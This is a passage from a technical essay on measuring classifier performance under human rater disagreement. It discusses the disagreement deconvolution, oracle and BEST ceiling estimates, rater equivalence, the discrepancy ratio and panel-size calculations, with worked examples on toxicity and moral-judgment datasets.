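They acknowledge the assumption and say an evaluator can drop it by collecting C times as many repeat labels, enough to measure how often raters switch from each label to each of the others. This seems affordable with two labels. With ten it would be a large project, and an evaluator might do better to measure only the few common confusions.

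### One f for different comments

In the stratum from the earlier example, raters never flip on half of the comments and flip 40% of the time on the other half, so every comment gets an f of .14. The table shows one comment of each kind. Raters call both toxic 60% of the time, but on the first, raters disagree with each other and never flip, while on the second, "toxic" is everyone's primary label.

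| | True share of "toxic" primary labels | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Firm opinions | 60% | 64% |
| Inconsistent raters | 100% | 64% |
| Average | 80% | 64% |

The errors on the two comments don't cancel. The average is too low, so a classifier that removed both comments would be more popular than its adjusted score suggests.

Gordon and colleagues concede that the correction may not reduce noise if raters' consistency varies. They reply that it would remove too much dissent only if an unusual number of flips landed on one item, which becomes exponentially less likely as the number of raters grows. They also point to the lower KL divergence in their validation. The first argument doesn't cover our example, because nobody flipped on the first comment. That comment loses real dissent because it shares a stratum with a comment on which people waver, and more raters would not help. The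 validation is the better reply, though it shows only that the correction improved the splits on average, not that it did so for every kind of comment.

The correction is most likely to erase the views of a small minority who hold them firmly. If 10% of the raters belong to a group that a comment insults, and they alone call it toxic, an f of .1 or more in that stratum removes their judgment completely. A comment that offends a whole group would then count the same in the adjusted score as one that offends nobody. To guard against this, an evaluator can check whether the dissenters on such items repeat their answers more reliably than other raters.

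### Strata based on a few votes

Jigsaw comments have between four and ten raters, so the observed split that determines a comment's stratum is uncertain. With four raters, the share who call a comment toxic can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so the comment can't fall into most of the 20 strata. If 80% of people would call a comment toxic, four randomly chosen raters will all do so 41% of the time. The comment is then grouped with the unanimous ones, and its raters' inconsistency counts towards that stratum's f.

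A more basic problem is that the same votes determine both p and f. If two raters mislabel an obvious comment by mistake, it can look contested and receive the f of truly contested comments. An evaluator with enough labels could use half of each item's raters to choose its stratum and apply the correction to the other half's votes.

Gordon and colleagues also point out that the method needs labels that still contain the original disagreement. Some projects have raters discuss hard items, or revise the instructions until they agree. If this pushes raters towards one answer before the data reach the evaluator, the deconvolution can't recover what they first thought.

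### How much can the settings change a score?

A larger f raises the score of any classifier that mostly agrees with the majority. In the hundred-item test, the majority oracle agrees with 80% of the raw labels. Its adjusted score is 83% if f on the split items is .2, and 88% if f is .3. If f is .4, the score is 100%, because the adjustment removes all the dissent.

The choice of method for estimating f can matter more than the amount of data. For Jigsaw, Gordon and colleagues recalculated the oracle's scores at both ends of their recommended range for the self-disagreement rate. Precision stayed between .773 and .781, and recall between .477 and .496. Using SVD instead of repeat labels raised precision to .806 and recall to .623, above both ranges. The ranges cover only chance variation in the repeat labels, not the possibility that an assumption is wrong.

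A competitor free to choose the settings could therefore gain 13 points of recall without changing the classifier, so it is important to fix them in advance. Gordon and colleagues also ask researchers to add "disagreement-adjusted" before the metric's name. It would help more to also report the raw score, f, and the method used to obtain f. The raw score requires no noise model, and a reader who distrusts the reported f can redo the calculation with another.

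"The Disagreement Deconvolution" leaves formal limits on the method's errors to future work and defends its assumptions mainly by comparison with earlier evaluation practice. Majority voting also makes an assumption about noise, since it treats every minority vote as an error. The comparison is a fair defence against the majority label, but a weaker one against raw disaggregation, which is just as simple and leaves the noise visible.

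### Later work

Researchers have borrowed from the deconvolution and proposed alternatives to it, but none of the works discussed here repeats its validation on new data. Papenmeier and colleagues summarise it in their study of perceived accuracy but do not test it. They also get its main result backwards, reporting that scores fell most on classic machine-learning tasks.

The closest successor is the method in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026), which estimates a noise rate for each rater instead of each stratum and doesn't need repeat labels. The model assumes that a rater's answer normally comes from the item's distribution of labels, and otherwise from a background distribution that is the same for every item. The expectation-maximization algorithm alternates between estimating the items' distributions and the raters' noise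 rates until the estimates are consistent with each other. It can separate the distributions from the noise rates because each rater labels many items and each item has several raters.

A noise rate in this model differs from f. A rater who wavers between two reasonable answers may look perfectly reliable, because both answers fit the item's distribution. The method can therefore be used to identify careless raters, but not to determine whether a careful rater would give the same label again.

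Inoshita tested the method on artificial data with known noise. When the data imitated GoEmotions, a collection of texts averaging 3.4 raters each, the true noise rate was .212 and the average estimate was .375. The estimates still ranked the raters well, with correlations of .88 to .96. The error fell to .018 only with 15 raters per item. With three or four, the method could not separate noise from the distortions that small samples cause, and in these realistic tests it removed too much disagreement. In one case it estimated the lowest possible error rate at .216 when the true value was .373.

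Inoshita therefore uses the corrected figure only as a cautious lower limit on the disagreement that remains. The correction lowered the estimated minimum error from .173 to .137 on a dataset of offensive tweets and from .206 to .139 on one of ironic texts, so most of the disagreement remained in both cases. The artificial tests don't apply directly to the 2021 method, which uses repeat labels, but they show that estimating noise without repeat labels is risky on a dataset with few raters.

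*NUTMEG* (2025) addresses the danger to minorities more directly. It estimates how competent each rater is and infers a separate label for each group of raters, so a group can keep its own answer while the method discounts spammers, who label at random. In experiments with artificial data, it recovered the groups' different labels and still identified spammers, even with few labels per group. On real data, models trained on the cleaned labels made more accurate predictions. But the evaluator has to know which group each rater belongs to, and because each group gets only one label per item, the method may still treat someone who firmly disagrees with their own group as noise.

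*Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) evaluates models that predict each rater's own label, without correcting those labels for slips. One of its metrics computes an F1 score for each rater and averages the scores, so raters who labeled more items do not count for more. Using uncorrected labels is reasonable for comparing models on the same data, where the noise is the same for all of them, but the scores will understate how well a model predicts what raters would say on reflection.

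## Estimating the best score a classifier could reach

A disagreement-adjusted accuracy of 78% may come from a poor classifier or a contested task. In the hundred-item test, where people divide 60 to 40 on half of the items, no classifier can score above 80%, so 78% is close to the best possible score. If everyone agreed on every item, a classifier with the same score would be wrong on more than a fifth of them. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to know the ceiling, the highest score any classifier could get on the same items with the same metric.

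A common mistake is to use the agreement between raters as the ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found in simulations that a system can agree with a rater more than two raters agree with each other, especially when the raters are noisy. For example, a model that always gives the popular answer agrees with raters more often than they agree with each other.

### Where the majority oracle is the ceiling

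The majority oracle gets the highest possible score on individual agreement. A classifier has to output one label per item, and the share of people who agree with it can't exceed the share who chose the most popular label. The oracle outputs that label for every item, so no classifier can beat its average.

The argument fails for metrics that depend on the whole set of items. In Gordon and colleagues' own results on Jigsaw, the LSTM had an adjusted recall of .499 and the oracle had .494, although they describe the oracle's scores as the highest that any classifier could hope to achieve. The difference is tiny, but no classifier should exceed a true maximum. The precision and recall figures imply that the LSTM flagged about 50% more comments than the oracle did. Flagging more comments is an easy way to raise recall, since a classifier that flagged everything would have a recall of 1.

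Precision has the opposite weakness, since a classifier can raise it by flagging only the few comments that nearly everyone calls toxic. Because neither metric has a useful ceiling by itself, an evaluator can estimate the highest possible precision at a given recall.

The oracle's yes-or-no outputs also limit its ROC AUC, as they did on Jigsaw. Suppose the shares of people who call four comments toxic are .9, .6, .4 and .1. The majority oracle flags two of them and gets a ROC AUC of .75. A classifier that ranks the comments by these shares gets .825. (Both figures count a comment's own toxic and non-toxic labels as tied pairs, as happens in a test set with ten labels per comment. Without these pairs, as in the earlier example, the scores are .80 and .89.)

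The oracle isn't optimal for F1 either. On the same four comments, its precision and recall are both .75, so its F1 is .75. If it also flagged the third comment, which 40% of people call toxic, precision would fall to .63 but recall would rise to .95, for an F1 of .76. In general, flagging another comment raises F1 if the share of people who call it toxic is more than half of the current F1. The oracle's precision and recall on Jigsaw give an F1 of about .60, so it could raise its F1 by also flagging comments that just over 30% of raters call toxic.

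| Metric | What the best possible classifier does |
|---|---|
| Individual agreement | Outputs each item's most popular label |
| ROC AUC | Ranks items by the share of people who choose the positive label |
| Precision at a fixed recall | Flags items in that order until it reaches the required recall |
| F1 | Flags items in that order, down to the cut-off that gives the highest F1 |
| Cross-entropy | Outputs the verdict split itself |

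### Ceilings from small panels

An evaluator would need the true verdict splits to compute any of these ceilings exactly. Gordon and colleagues suggest running the oracle on a small pilot dataset before collecting a full one, because 1,000 examples may be enough to estimate the oracle's score even if they are far too few to train a good classifier. That number of items is reasonable, but the estimate can still be badly wrong if each item has only a few raters.

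Suppose people split 60 to 40 on an item and five of them label it. The simplest method takes the majority label of the five and computes the share of those same five labels that match it. This share is at least 60%, because at least three of the five must be in the majority, and it rises to 80% if they split four to one and 100% if they all agree. On average it is about 70%.

To avoid counting the same votes twice, an evaluator can set one rater aside, take the majority label of the other four (breaking ties at random), and check whether the fifth rater agrees. This gives about .53 on average, which is too low because four raters often pick the less popular label by chance, and a real oracle never would.

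| Raters per item | Same labels pick and score the majority | Held-out rater scores the majority | True ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .76 | .52 | .60 |
| 5 | .70 | .53 | .60 |
| 10 | .65 | .55 | .60 |
| 50 | .60 | .58 | .60 |

Adding items doesn't remove the bias, because the average still converges to the wrong number. The bias is much smaller on items where people mostly agree. For example, with a 90 to 10 split and five raters, the two methods give .90 and .88.

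A classifier that hasn't seen the votes doesn't have this upward bias. If it always gave the more popular answer to 60–40 items, it would score .60 on average, regardless of the number of raters. Dividing this by a ceiling of .70 would make the classifier appear to reach only about 85% of the possible score, even though it couldn't do any better.

The 2021 paper's oracle takes each majority from the dataset's own labels, so its raw scores have this upward bias. The bias should be negligible for the photographs, which have about 50 labels each, and larger for contested Jigsaw comments, which have at most ten. Correcting it would therefore lower the raw scores more on Jigsaw than on the photographs, which would strengthen the paper's conclusion that toxicity is the more contested task.

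### The BEST estimator

The two methods err in opposite directions because neither accounts for how uncertain a split is after a few votes. Lourie and colleagues developed an estimator that does, called BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus). It uses the votes on all the items to determine how much weight to give the votes on any one of them.

The model has two parts. First, each item has a true split pᵢ, and the splits vary from item to item according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for sets of proportions. Second, the Kᵢ raters of an item are independent draws from its split, so their vote counts Yᵢ follow a multinomial distribution:

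pᵢ ~ Dirichlet(α)

Yᵢ ~ Multinomial(pᵢ, Kᵢ).

The vector α has one number per label, which works like a count of votes that every item already has for that label before anyone rates it. If α is (2, 2) and all five raters call a comment toxic, the estimated toxic share is (2 + 5) / (4 + 5) = 78% rather than 100%. A small α implies that raters are nearly unanimous on most items, so the same five votes would put the estimate much closer to 100%.

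The evaluator then follows four steps:

1. Fit α by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the vote counts in the dataset most probable.
2. For each item, combine α with the votes. The possible splits then follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α + Yᵢ, the posterior.
3. Draw one split per item from its posterior, and score an oracle that knows these splits against the actual votes.
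4. Repeat this between 2,000 and 10,000 times and average the scores.

Like the method that gave .70, BEST uses the same votes twice, but it doesn't assume that the panel's majority matches the majority of all people. Suppose that each comment in one half of the dataset would be called toxic by 60% of people, each comment in the other half by 40%, and that the model has the correct percentage for each comment. The table shows the results with five raters.

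| Vote | How often it occurs | Chance that the panel's majority is the real majority | Share of votes the oracle is expected to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 9% | 88% | 88% |
| 4 to 1 | 34% | 77% | 66% |
| 3 to 2 | 58% | 60% | 52% |

For a vote of 4 to 1, the oracle has a 77% chance of matching four of the five votes and a 23% chance of matching only one, so it matches 66% of the votes on average. Weighting the last column by how often each vote occurs gives exactly 60%, the true ceiling.

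In practice the model has to learn the distribution of splits from the data, and the shape it assumes for that distribution may be wrong. Lourie and colleagues tested the estimate in three simulations where they knew the oracle's true score. The table gives the estimate's relative error.

| Simulation | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes resembling those on the anecdotes | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
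| Three raters per item | 1.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Splits that don't follow a single Dirichlet distribution | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

An error of 1.1% on a true score of .80 is less than one percentage point, which is impressive with only three raters. However, only the last simulation tests a case where the Dirichlet assumption is wrong, and the mixture of Dirichlets it uses instead is a fairly mild departure.

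An evaluator can check the assumption by comparing the votes the fitted model predicts with the votes in the data. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) did this with the two-label version of the model, using experts' votes on the "critical view of safety", a check that surgeons make during gallbladder removal. The fitted model predicted 362, 136, 102 and 101 cases in four categories of vote, and the actual numbers were 360, 146, 90 and 104. A close match doesn't prove that the model is right, since different distributions of splits can produce similar votes when each item has few raters, but a poor match would be a clear warning.

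BEST also assumes that raters vote independently. This may not hold for the anecdotes, which come from a Reddit forum where people can read other comments before voting, although the comments appear below the response form. If some voters follow the majority, the votes will look more unanimous than people's own opinions, and the estimated ceiling will be too high. BEST further assumes that the number of raters doesn't depend on how they vote. The Jigsaw data break this assumption because contested comments received extra raters.

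### What the ceiling shows about moral judgments

The SCRUPLES project has a second dataset, of dilemmas, in which crowd workers choose the less ethical of two briefly described actions. The table shows test results for the dilemmas and the anecdotes. Lower cross-entropy is better, so its "ceiling" is the lowest expected value an oracle could reach.

| | Anecdotes, macro F1 | Anecdotes, cross-entropy | Dilemmas, macro F1 | Dilemmas, cross-entropy |
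|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained model on each metric | .305 | 1.030 | .783 | .566 |
| People | .490 | Not measured | .804 | Not measured |
| BEST estimate | .707 | .742 | .846 | .498 |

The model's F1 on the anecdotes was .305, far below the ceiling of .707, so the anecdotes' moral ambiguity cannot explain most of the low score. The models had much less room to improve on the dilemmas, where they were already close to the ceiling. Lourie and colleagues think the models had trouble understanding complicated stories rather than learning simple moral norms.

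Much of the gap between the F1 ceiling of .707 and a perfect score of 1 comes from the small number of votes. F1 compares the oracle's answer, which is the one the whole community favours, with the label that got the most votes on each anecdote. The median anecdote has only eight votes, and those eight voters may favour a different answer. The gap would shrink if more people voted, but the cross-entropy of .742 would not, because it measures how divided the community is. A classifier designed to maximise F1 could also in principle score above .707, because the oracle outputs the most likely label, which Lourie and colleagues acknowledge isn't optimal for every metric.

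Another limitation is that BEST doesn't correct the votes for raters' inconsistency, so it estimates the ceiling for raw disaggregation. An evaluator who reports a score corrected with the disagreement deconvolution needs to correct the ceiling in the same way.

### How many people is a classifier worth?

A manager may be less interested in a theoretical maximum than in whether to use the classifier or pay people to do the work. Resnick and colleagues propose a measure for this decision, rater equivalence, which is the size of the smallest panel of human raters whose combined judgment scores as well as the classifier. To estimate it, an evaluator needs several labels per item:

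1. For each item, set one rater's label aside for scoring.
2. Choose k of the remaining raters and combine their labels into one answer.
3. Score this answer against the label set aside, and average over up to 200 random ways of dividing the raters.
4. Repeat with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The resulting scores form the power curve.
5. Score the classifier against the same held-out labels, and find the panel size at which the curve reaches its score.

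If the classifier's score falls between the scores of two panel sizes, the method interpolates linearly between them. In Resnick and colleagues' example, a classifier scores 0.13, a little more than one rater and slightly less than two, and its rater equivalence is 1.96. This corresponds to using two raters for 96% of the items and one rater for the rest. If the largest available panel scores lower than the classifier, the evaluator can only report a minimum for the rater equivalence.

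The .53 from the held-out method is one point on such a curve. It underestimates the ceiling, but it correctly measures how well a panel of four would do. We can calculate more points on the curve for the hundred-item test.

| Who decides | Individual agreement |
|---|---|
| One rater | 76.0% |
| Majority of 3 | 76.5% |
| Majority of 7 | 77.1% |
| Majority of 17 | 78.0% |
| Unlimited panel (the majority oracle) | 80.0% |

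Two of the imperfect classifiers from the start had the same majority-scored accuracy, 90%. The one that made its ten errors on split items has an individual agreement of 78%, so it is worth about 17 raters, while the one that made them on unanimous items has an individual agreement of 70% and is worth less than one.

The table also shows why large rater equivalences are imprecise. On contested items, each additional rater adds very little, so the power curve is almost flat. If the first classifier's score fell by one percentage point, to 77%, its rater equivalence would drop from 17 to about 7. A flattening curve also makes estimates from small datasets too high on average. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose true rater equivalence is five. With few items, an estimate of seven or more is fairly likely by chance, but an estimate of three or less is not.

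### Combining the panel's votes

The result depends on how the evaluator combines the panel's labels, because a bad method lowers the panel's score and makes the classifier look better by comparison. For example, if the evaluator uses label frequencies as probabilities, a panel of one rater who votes "toxic" gives a 100% chance that the next rater will also say "toxic". This overconfidence greatly worsens the panel's cross-entropy when the next rater disagrees.

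Resnick and colleagues developed the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner to make better use of a few votes. It predicts the next rater's label from how often each label came next on other items with the same votes. If the next label was positive on 90% of the items that had two positive labels and one negative, it predicts a 90% chance that the next rater will choose positive. It is called anonymous because it doesn't use the raters' identities.

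They prove that, given enough items, no other way of combining anonymous votes does better on cross-entropy or any other proper scoring rule (a rule under which reporting your true probabilities gives the best expected score). Rater equivalence is then as low as it can be, so the comparison doesn't overstate the classifier's performance. The proof doesn't cover accuracy or ROC AUC.

Their three case studies reanalyse published datasets, using this combiner and cross-entropy.

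| Task | What makes the prediction | Rater equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | Jigsaw's classifier, with calibrated probabilities | 7.63 |
| Personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | The same classifier, uncalibrated | 4.24 |
| Credibility of news events (CREDBANK) | A classifier based on the language of tweets | 0.48 |
| Which of two images people prefer | The images' net upvotes on Reddit | 2.39 |

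Calibration adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match how often raters choose each label. It hardly affects the ranking of comments, yet it raised the attack classifier's rater equivalence from 4.24 to 7.63. Wulczyn and colleagues had originally reported that their model did better than groups of three raters but worse than groups of five. They scored it against the majority of ten raters, on a sample that included extra comments from blocked users. The new analysis scored it against one held-out rater at a time, on a random sample of 2,000 comments. The confidence interval for 7.63 is wide because the power curve is flat at that point. So the classifier seems to perform as well as a group of several raters, but the evidence doesn't establish whether that means five or ten.

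The news classifier looks much worse. It adds almost nothing to the base rate, although the original paper reported precision and recall between 50 and 75%. Overall, 79.7% of labels were "certainly accurate", compared with 83.1% when the classifier was most confident and 77.7% when it was least confident. Using the classifier reduced uncertainty about the next label by only 0.0023 bits.

However, one human rater isn't very informative on this task either. After one person says "certainly accurate", the chance that the next person does too is 81.4%, and after any other answer it is 73.1%. By our calculation, knowing the first person's answer reduces uncertainty about the next person's by about .005 bits, so a classifier worth about half a rater provides very little information. A low rater equivalence shows that a classifier does worse than people, but a classifier with a high one may still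 not make useful predictions.

On the image task, users said which of two pictures they preferred, and the "classifier" picked the one with more net votes on Reddit. Most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes, but the vote totals predicted preferences less well than a poll of three people. This result depended heavily on the combiner. When Resnick and colleagues used simple frequencies instead, the same Reddit votes were equivalent to 11.41 raters.

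A manager can turn a rater equivalence into a budget by multiplying it by the cost of a label. But it is measured on the test set, and people may change what they write once a classifier starts removing their comments, so a classifier equivalent to five raters before deployment could be equivalent to fewer afterwards.

### The discrepancy ratio

Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, also compare a model with people, but only with individuals. Their measure relates the model's disagreement with the raters to the raters' disagreement with each other. Using simple disagreement between labels, we can write it as

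discrepancy ratio = average disagreement between model and rater / average disagreement between two raters.

In the hundred-item test, two randomly chosen raters disagree 24% of the time (48% on the split items and never on the others). The classifier with an individual agreement of 78% disagrees with 22% of labels, so its ratio is .22 / .24 = .92. The classifier with 70% has a ratio of .30 / .24 = 1.25. A ratio below 1 means the classifier agrees with raters more than they agree with each other. When both measures use simple agreement, this is the same as a rater equivalence above 1.

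Calculating the ratio takes less data than calculating a power curve. For tasks with two labels, Lovchinsky and colleagues show that aggregate statistics of the labels are enough. They use the ratio on two medical imaging tasks and report that their models outperform even the best human experts in the data. As with GPT-4's moral judgments, closer agreement with people doesn't show that the diagnoses are more often correct.

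A ratio below 1 doesn't reveal how far the model is from its ceiling, because the lowest possible ratio depends on the task.

| Split on every item | Majority oracle's disagreement | Disagreement between two raters | Lowest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | .10 | .18 | .56 |
| 80 to 20 | .20 | .32 | .63 |
| 60 to 40 | .40 | .48 | .83 |
| 50 to 50 | .50 | .50 | 1.00 |

A ratio of .85 is close to perfect on items where raters split 60–40, but leaves a lot of room for improvement on items where they split 90–10. On items where raters split evenly, an expert, a coin flip and the best possible model all score the same.

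*Learn2Agree* (2021) uses a version based on agreement, in which a value above 1 means the model does better than the average annotator. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa and passes each kappa through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. This avoids dividing by zero when annotators agree no better than chance, but it makes large differences look small. If two annotators have a kappa of .2 and the model has a kappa of .4 with each of them, the ratio is only 1.09. Results from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

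### Reporting a score with its ceiling

Gordon and colleagues recommend using the disagreement-adjusted score to describe users' experience, because users who disagree with a decision are just as unhappy even if no classifier could have pleased more people. To compare technical performance across tasks, they suggest dividing the adjusted score by the oracle's score. If both matter, they advise reporting both numbers.

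| | Adjusted agreement | Ceiling | Score divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for photographs | 88% | 98% | 90% |
| Classifier for comments | 76% | 80% | 95% |

In this invented example, the comment classifier is closer to the best possible result, but people disagree with twice as many of its decisions. Its developers would gain little from training a better model. They could instead try to reduce the disagreement, for instance with clearer instructions, or design the platform so that contested comments don't depend on one automatic decision.

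The division only makes sense if the ceiling is valid. The majority oracle gives a valid ceiling for individual agreement, but using it as the ceiling for the LSTM's other scores on Jigsaw produces strange results.

| Metric | LSTM | Majority oracle | LSTM divided by oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | .499 | .494 | 101% |
| ROC AUC | .726 | .734 | 99% |
| Precision | .514 | .774 | 66% |

The LSTM's precision is two thirds of the oracle's, but someone who saw only the ROC AUC would conclude that the LSTM could hardly improve. The correct upper limit for ROC AUC is the score of a classifier that ranks comments by their true splits, which would be higher than .734.

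The score and the ceiling also need to be calculated with the same items, weights and correction for inconsistency. Suppose the flip probability is .3 on the split items in the hundred-item test. The classifier with a raw score of 78% then has an adjusted score of 82.5%. Dividing this by the adjusted ceiling of 87.5% gives 94%, whereas dividing it by the raw ceiling of 80% gives 103%.

Dividing a score by the ceiling also gives credit for guessing. A coin flip would get 50% on the hundred-item test, or 63% of the ceiling. An evaluator can first subtract a baseline from both the score and the ceiling, but the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. On the SCRUPLES tasks, assigning equal probability to every label gives a cross-entropy of 1.609 for the anecdotes and .693 for the dilemmas. On both tasks, the best models closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the BEST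 estimate.

But the labels on the anecdotes are uneven, with 54% of votes blaming the other person. Judging by these frequencies, a model that ignored the stories and always predicted the overall proportions would score about 1.13. The best model closed only about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and the ceiling. The paper's own baseline of this kind scored 1.609, which is hard to reconcile with the frequencies. Publishing the score, the ceiling and the baseline separately lets readers make whichever comparison they need.

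A single ratio can still hide where a classifier goes wrong. *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs* (2026) recommends reporting results separately by level of expert agreement, and calls this critical when overall performance is below 80%. Strong and weak systems are easiest to tell apart on items where experts agree, because all systems score similarly on items where experts are evenly divided.

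A better system can score worse than a weaker one on disputed items, where experts disagree. *When accuracy hides risk* uses a fitted model to predict the errors of recognisers that differ in quality but all wrongly confirm 10% of cases overall. In the model, as a recogniser improves, its rate of false confirmations falls towards 2% on clear cases but rises from 13% towards 30% on disputed ones. Eleven real systems followed this pattern, with a rank correlation of .89 between overall quality and errors on disputed cases. The evidence is not conclusive, because the systems shared development data and the confidence interval runs from −.03 to .92.

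## How many raters are needed to estimate how verdicts on an item divide

The number of raters an item needs depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If there are many items, one rater per item is enough to estimate how often a classifier agrees with an individual rater. Identifying the label that most people would give a particular item takes more raters, and estimating what share of people would give it each label usually takes even more.

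A 1,000-item test with the same proportions as the hundred-item test would have 500 unanimous items and 500 split 60 to 40. If one random rater labels each item, a classifier that matches every majority label should match about 800 of the raters' labels. In 95% of such tests, chance moves the result by less than about 2.5 percentage points, so one label per item already gives a fairly precise average. But the evaluator can't tell which items divide people, because a single label looks the same whether everyone would give it or only 60% would. The raters also have to be different people, because if one person labeled all 1,000 items, the result would only measure agreement with that person.

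### The sampling error of one panel

Suppose a share p of people would call a comment toxic, and K randomly chosen raters label it. Count each "toxic" label as 1 and each other label as 0. With probability p, a label is too high by 1 − p, and otherwise it is too low by p. The average squared error of one label is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging K independent labels divides this by K. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the panel's share and the true share, is the square root:

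√(p(1 − p)/K).

The table shows the results for an item on which people split 60 to 40. If an even-sized panel ties, a coin flip decides the majority.

| Raters (K) | Standard error of the share | Chance that the panel's majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | .28 | 35% |
| 5 | .22 | 32% |
| 10 | .15 | 27% |
| 25 | .10 | 15% |
| 50 | .07 | 8% |
| 100 | .05 | 2% |

With five raters, the typical error is more than twice the distance between a 60–40 split and an even one. Halving the error takes four times as many raters. A 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors, so a margin of ±10 points requires

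K = 1.96² × .24 / .10² ≈ 92 raters.

Items on which people mostly agree need far fewer.

| What the evaluator wants to know | 90–10 split | 60–40 split | 52–48 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority label, with 95% confidence | 3 raters | 67 raters | About 1,700 raters |
| The split, within ±10 points at 95% confidence | 35 raters | 92 raters | 96 raters |

When people are almost evenly divided on an item, a hundred raters can show that the split is close to even, but not which side is the majority. This hardly matters for individual agreement, because a classifier agrees with nearly the same number of people whichever label it gives.

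*Minority Reports* (2025) proves a limit on how quickly a majority vote can improve. If a share p of raters hold the majority view, each rater added to a large panel multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly √(4p(1 − p)). That is a relative reduction of about 2% on a 60–40 item and 40% on a 90–10 item. Extra raters therefore help least on closely divided items, where small panels are most often wrong.

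All these numbers apply to labels as raters gave them. Correcting for raters' inconsistency makes the estimate less precise, because the disagreement deconvolution divides by 1 − 2f, which also enlarges the sampling error. On Jigsaw comments with a 60–40 split, f is about .176, so the standard error grows by a factor of 1.54. A margin of ±10 points then requires about 220 raters instead of 92, even if the estimate of f is exactly right.

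Estimating the split within a group takes as many raters from that group as estimating the overall split takes from the whole pool. If the group makes up 10% of the pool, getting 92 of its members would take about 920 randomly chosen raters. With five randomly chosen raters per item, 59% of the items would have no rater from the group. *NUTMEG* varied the minority's share of the pool from 10% to 50% and the number of raters per item from 3 to 15 in its experiments with artificial data. The method needed more labels per item to recover the true opinions of smaller minorities. Recruiting a fixed number of people from each group is much cheaper than enlarging a random panel.

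### More than two labels

The same formula gives the standard error for each label's share when there are several labels. However, errors on the separate labels accumulate in the estimate of the whole split. Total variation distance, introduced earlier, is half the sum of these errors. The average error of a share is about .8 standard errors, so if people divide evenly over C labels, the average distance between the panel's split and the true one is approximately

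0.4 × √((C − 1)/K).

An average distance of .10 takes about 16 raters with two labels, 32 with three and 64 with five.

The most popular label is also harder to identify when there are three options. Suppose 50% of people would choose one label, 30% another and 20% a third. A vote among five raters, with ties broken at random, misses the most popular label 39% of the time, compared with 32% on the 60–40 item, although that label leads by 20 points in both cases.

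Raters of the Scruples anecdotes choose among five labels, and the median anecdote has eight verdicts. The mean is about 19, because some stories attracted far more votes than others. In the development set of 2,500 anecdotes, 54% of verdicts blame the other person, 30% the author, 9% nobody and 5% everybody, and 2% ask for more information. If the community divided in these proportions over a single anecdote, the split estimated from eight verdicts would be wrong by an average of .23, or nearly a quarter of the votes.

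Even a unanimous vote can mislead on such a small panel. Lourie and colleagues give the example of someone who shut the door on a salesperson. All seven verdicts were against the salesperson. But if 35% of the community disagreed, seven verdicts would still be unanimous about 5% of the time. Many anecdotes have enough votes to separate near-consensus from deep division, but too few to distinguish a 60–40 split from a 75–25 one.

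### What large panels show

These calculations assume that raters are drawn at random from a stable population. Datasets with dozens of raters per item let researchers check whether small panels are as unreliable in practice as the formula predicts.

Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected 40 safety ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations. Around a quarter received between 15 and 25 votes each for "safe" and "unsafe". On items like these, three random raters would all agree 25% to 30% of the time, and the evaluator would have no sign that the conversation was contested. Five random raters would all agree 6% to 10% of the time.

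Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item. In the main task, raters choose one of three labels to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They selected 3,113 items from two existing datasets, SNLI and MNLI, on which only three of the original five raters had agreed. With 100 new raters, the majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. This is strong evidence against trusting a three-to-two vote, but the changed items make up only about 4% of the full SNLI development set and about 5% of the MNLI one.

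Some of the changes were large. Three of the original five raters thought that a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters said that the conclusion did not follow. If only 7% of people hold the original view, at least three of five random raters would share it about 0.3% of the time. The original vote could be a rare accident, found because the researchers searched thousands of items for close votes, or the two groups may have understood the instructions differently. Adding raters reduces the error from chance but doesn't correct for a difference in how the groups understood the instructions.

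Nie and colleagues also provide the best test of whether the split among 100 raters is stable. They recruited a second panel of 100 different people to label 200 items from each dataset, then compared the two panels' splits using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical splits. The next table includes a third dataset, in which raters chose the more likely of two explanations for an event. The prediction is approximate and assumes that both panels are random samples from the same population.

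| Source | Labels | Distance that sampling error predicts | Distance between the two panels | Items on which the majorities matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3 | .06 | .061 | 94% |
| MNLI | 3 | .06 | .070 | 86% |
| Likelier explanation | 2 | .04 | .042 | 97% |

The panels differed by about as much as expected by chance, so the splits seem to be a stable property of this pool of crowd workers, and the formula describes the remaining error well. But the two panels had different majority verdicts on one in seven MNLI items, which shows that many of those items split almost evenly.

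Adding raters reduces random variation between panels, but it does not remove a steady rate of careless answers, so a stable split can still contain mistakes. ChaosNLI's raters had to pass a test and a training phase, yet they averaged only about 92% accuracy on control items where more than 95% of people had agreed.

### Why error curves seem to level off at 20 raters

Other studies draw smaller samples from a large panel to find where additional raters stop helping, and several suggest that this happens at about 20 raters. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2017), in *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference*, used 180 items with 1,000 labels each. They added raters one at a time and measured the KL divergence between the sample's label distributions and those from all 1,000 labels. The average divergence was already very low at 15 or 20 raters.

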